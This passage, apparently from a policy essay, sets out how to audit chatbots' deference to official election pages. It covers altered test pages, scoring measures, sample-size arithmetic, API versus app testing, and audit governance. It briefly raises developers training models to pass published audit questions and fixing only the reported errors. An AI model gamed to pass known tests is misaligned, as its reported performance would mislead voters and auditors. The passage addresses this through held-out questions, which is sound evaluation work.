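To test deference itself, the auditor has to control what the model reads. A fixed set of saved pages replaces the live web search, and the official page among them comes in four versions:

- the sound page as the office published it
- a page with a changed answer, alongside a new statute or study that supports the change
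- a page with the same change, alongside a current statute or study that contradicts it
- a page with an obvious slip, such as a registration deadline after the election

Testing a model on both a supported and an unsupported change would reveal whether it trusts every official page or resists every change. A developer could then tell whether it had taught its model to recognise bad revisions or just to distrust revisions. The search results must always contain something that exposes a false page, since it would be unfair to blame a model for missing an error it had no way to find. The altered pages should stay inside the test, because a fake election page on the open web could mislead voters and other assistants.

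The auditor runs each prompt five times in fresh sessions, because the same model can answer differently each time, and should run all the conditions on the same days. States United wanted to know whether an account's history of election-sceptic browsing changed Google's answers, but it collected all 79 responses from that account after Google began replacing its summaries with links. It therefore couldn't separate the effect of the browsing history from that of the new format.

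### What to measure

The auditor can score the responses on five measures.

| Measure | Which answers it covers | What the auditor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Right jurisdiction | Those that depend on the place | Uses the right place's rules or, if the place is unclear, asks or states an assumption |
| Right body | Those to rule questions | Names or links to the competent authority for that matter |
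| Correct answer | All | Agrees with the dated key |
| Disclosed conflict | Those where the key records a conflict that matters to the user | Mentions the conflict |
| Unjustified override | Those where the official page was right | Contradicts the page or replaces its answer |

A model can do well on one measure by failing another. For example, it can avoid unjustified overrides by never contradicting an official page. It can disclose every real conflict by warning of one in every answer, so the auditor should also count warnings about conflicts that don't exist.

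An audit should count correct answers separately for accurate and false pages, because a single average would hide which model suits which conditions. Suppose an audit has 100 pages of each kind (all these figures are invented). One model repeats every page, so it gets all 100 accurate pages right and none of the false ones. Another gets 90 accurate pages and 80 false ones right. Over the whole test, the first model scores 50% and the second 85%. But if only 5% of real pages are false, the first would be right 95% of the time and the second 89.5%.

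Averages across countries can also hide failures. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* put 2,100 same-day news questions to six chatbots across six regions and languages. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but the overall scores hid a regional pattern. An audit of deference should publish every measure for each country and language.

### How many responses an audit needs

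Suppose an auditor wants to know whether models refer people to official sources less often in Spanish than in English. On loaded questions, de la Fuente and colleagues found referral rates of 81% in English and 69% in Spanish, so a gap of 12 percentage points is a realistic one to look for. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of independent responses needed in each language is then:

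n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.81 × 0.19 + 0.69 × 0.31))² ÷ 0.12² ≈ 203

Here 0.75 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Five runs of one prompt aren't independent, because a question that draws a referral once will probably draw one again. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the auditor needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as many responses as if the runs were independent. That is about 610 in each language, or 122 questions run five times each. Running 203 different questions once each would detect the gap just as well with a third of the responses. Repeats are still useful for showing whether two voters with the same question would get different answers.

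The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a pilot could replace it with an estimate. The auditor would need about 366 responses if the correlation were 0.2 and about 850 if it were 0.8. An auditor who compared five languages with English could test each at the 1% level to keep false alarms rare, but this would raise the number of responses needed per language from 610 to about 910.

With three forms of location and four versions of the page, the full design would take 7,320 responses from each model in each language. The auditor could halve that number by altering the pages only when the question names the place.

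The same arithmetic makes the 12-point gap less certain. de la Fuente and colleagues had 300 responses in each language, from 50 questions put to six models. If different models' answers to the same question also correlate at 0.5, the 300 are equivalent to only about 86 independent responses, and a gap of this size could be due to chance. Matching the questions across languages partly offsets this, because it removes some of the variation in difficulty. An AI coder also marked the responses, and people checked only about 30 of them (5%). The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For any one model, 50 questions per language could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 25 points or more.

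### Programming interfaces and consumer apps

An auditor who wants to control which pages a model reads has to use its programming interface, which lets software send prompts straight to the model. Voters use the app, which may have a different system prompt, other filters and extra features, such as ChatGPT's voting information from Democracy Works or Claude's TurboVote banner. De la Fuente and colleagues used the programming interface for five of their six models and warn that voters may see different answers.

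Developers have used this gap to dismiss audits. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which experts rated 130 responses from five models and judged about half of the responses inaccurate. CBS News reports that a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't precisely reflect how people use chatbots. Meta also pointed out that the researchers had tested Llama 2, a model for developers, and said that its public chatbot had directed users to election authorities in most of its answers to the same prompts. That was a fair point about Meta's own app, but other businesses build products on developer models, and people who use those products don't get Meta's safeguards.

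An auditor can send the altered pages through the interface, and a smaller set of ordinary questions through both the interface and the app to measure the difference between them. Testers in each country should use local accounts and phones where they can, since a VPN changes only the apparent location. They should score the generated text and the banner separately.

Developers could make regional audits much easier by offering a test mode that reproduces the app, including its system prompt, location signal and banners. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, tested chatbots before three German state elections in 2024 and found that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on some of the chatbots.

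### Who should run audits and see the results

A developer has the best access to its own models but also the strongest interest in a favorable result. Outside auditors have interests too. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* discloses that its writer is one of Forum AI's experts and a board member of Democracy Works, whose information both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Every auditor should publish such ties. Election offices can help write the answer key, but they shouldn't be the only judges of answers about their own pages.

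On 13 May 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to seven AI companies (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). They asked whether the companies had audited their models' answers about candidates for federal office, whether they would publish the methods and findings before November, and how quickly each company corrects errors that a candidate reports. The letter can't compel the companies to answer, but the questions are good.

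Their last request is more doubtful. They asked the companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign sites, congressional sites and other sources that candidates control. A candidate's site is the best source for what the candidate promises, but weak evidence about the candidate's record or opponent. The signatories also have such sites. An audit that rewarded models for deferring to these sites would have the ground truth problem again.

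The European Union has firmer powers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must now assess and mitigate systemic risks (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December.

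Under the Act, these risks include harm to elections and public health. A designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. Researchers approved by regulators can also request data. But the audit covers whether the company has met its legal duties, and a company could pass even if its assistant sent voters in Porto to the wrong office. The August decision included no other AI assistant. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the decision raises to stay open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

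OpenAI could still use its risk assessment to report the five measures for each EU country and language. Elsewhere, developers could pay into a common fund for an independent group with national panels. The group would choose its own questions and publish without the developers' approval. It should release its rubric, answer keys, saved pages and most of its questions, but keep some questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

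The secret questions would also show whether a correction extended beyond the reported errors. AlgorithmWatch reported its findings on the elections of 1 September 2024 in Thuringia and Saxony to the companies, then used Brandenburg's election three weeks later to see whether the answers had changed. An auditor of deference could likewise report errors, wait a few weeks and then ask the secret questions. If a model got the published deadlines right but still sent people to the wrong offices on the secret questions, its developer would have fixed only the published examples.
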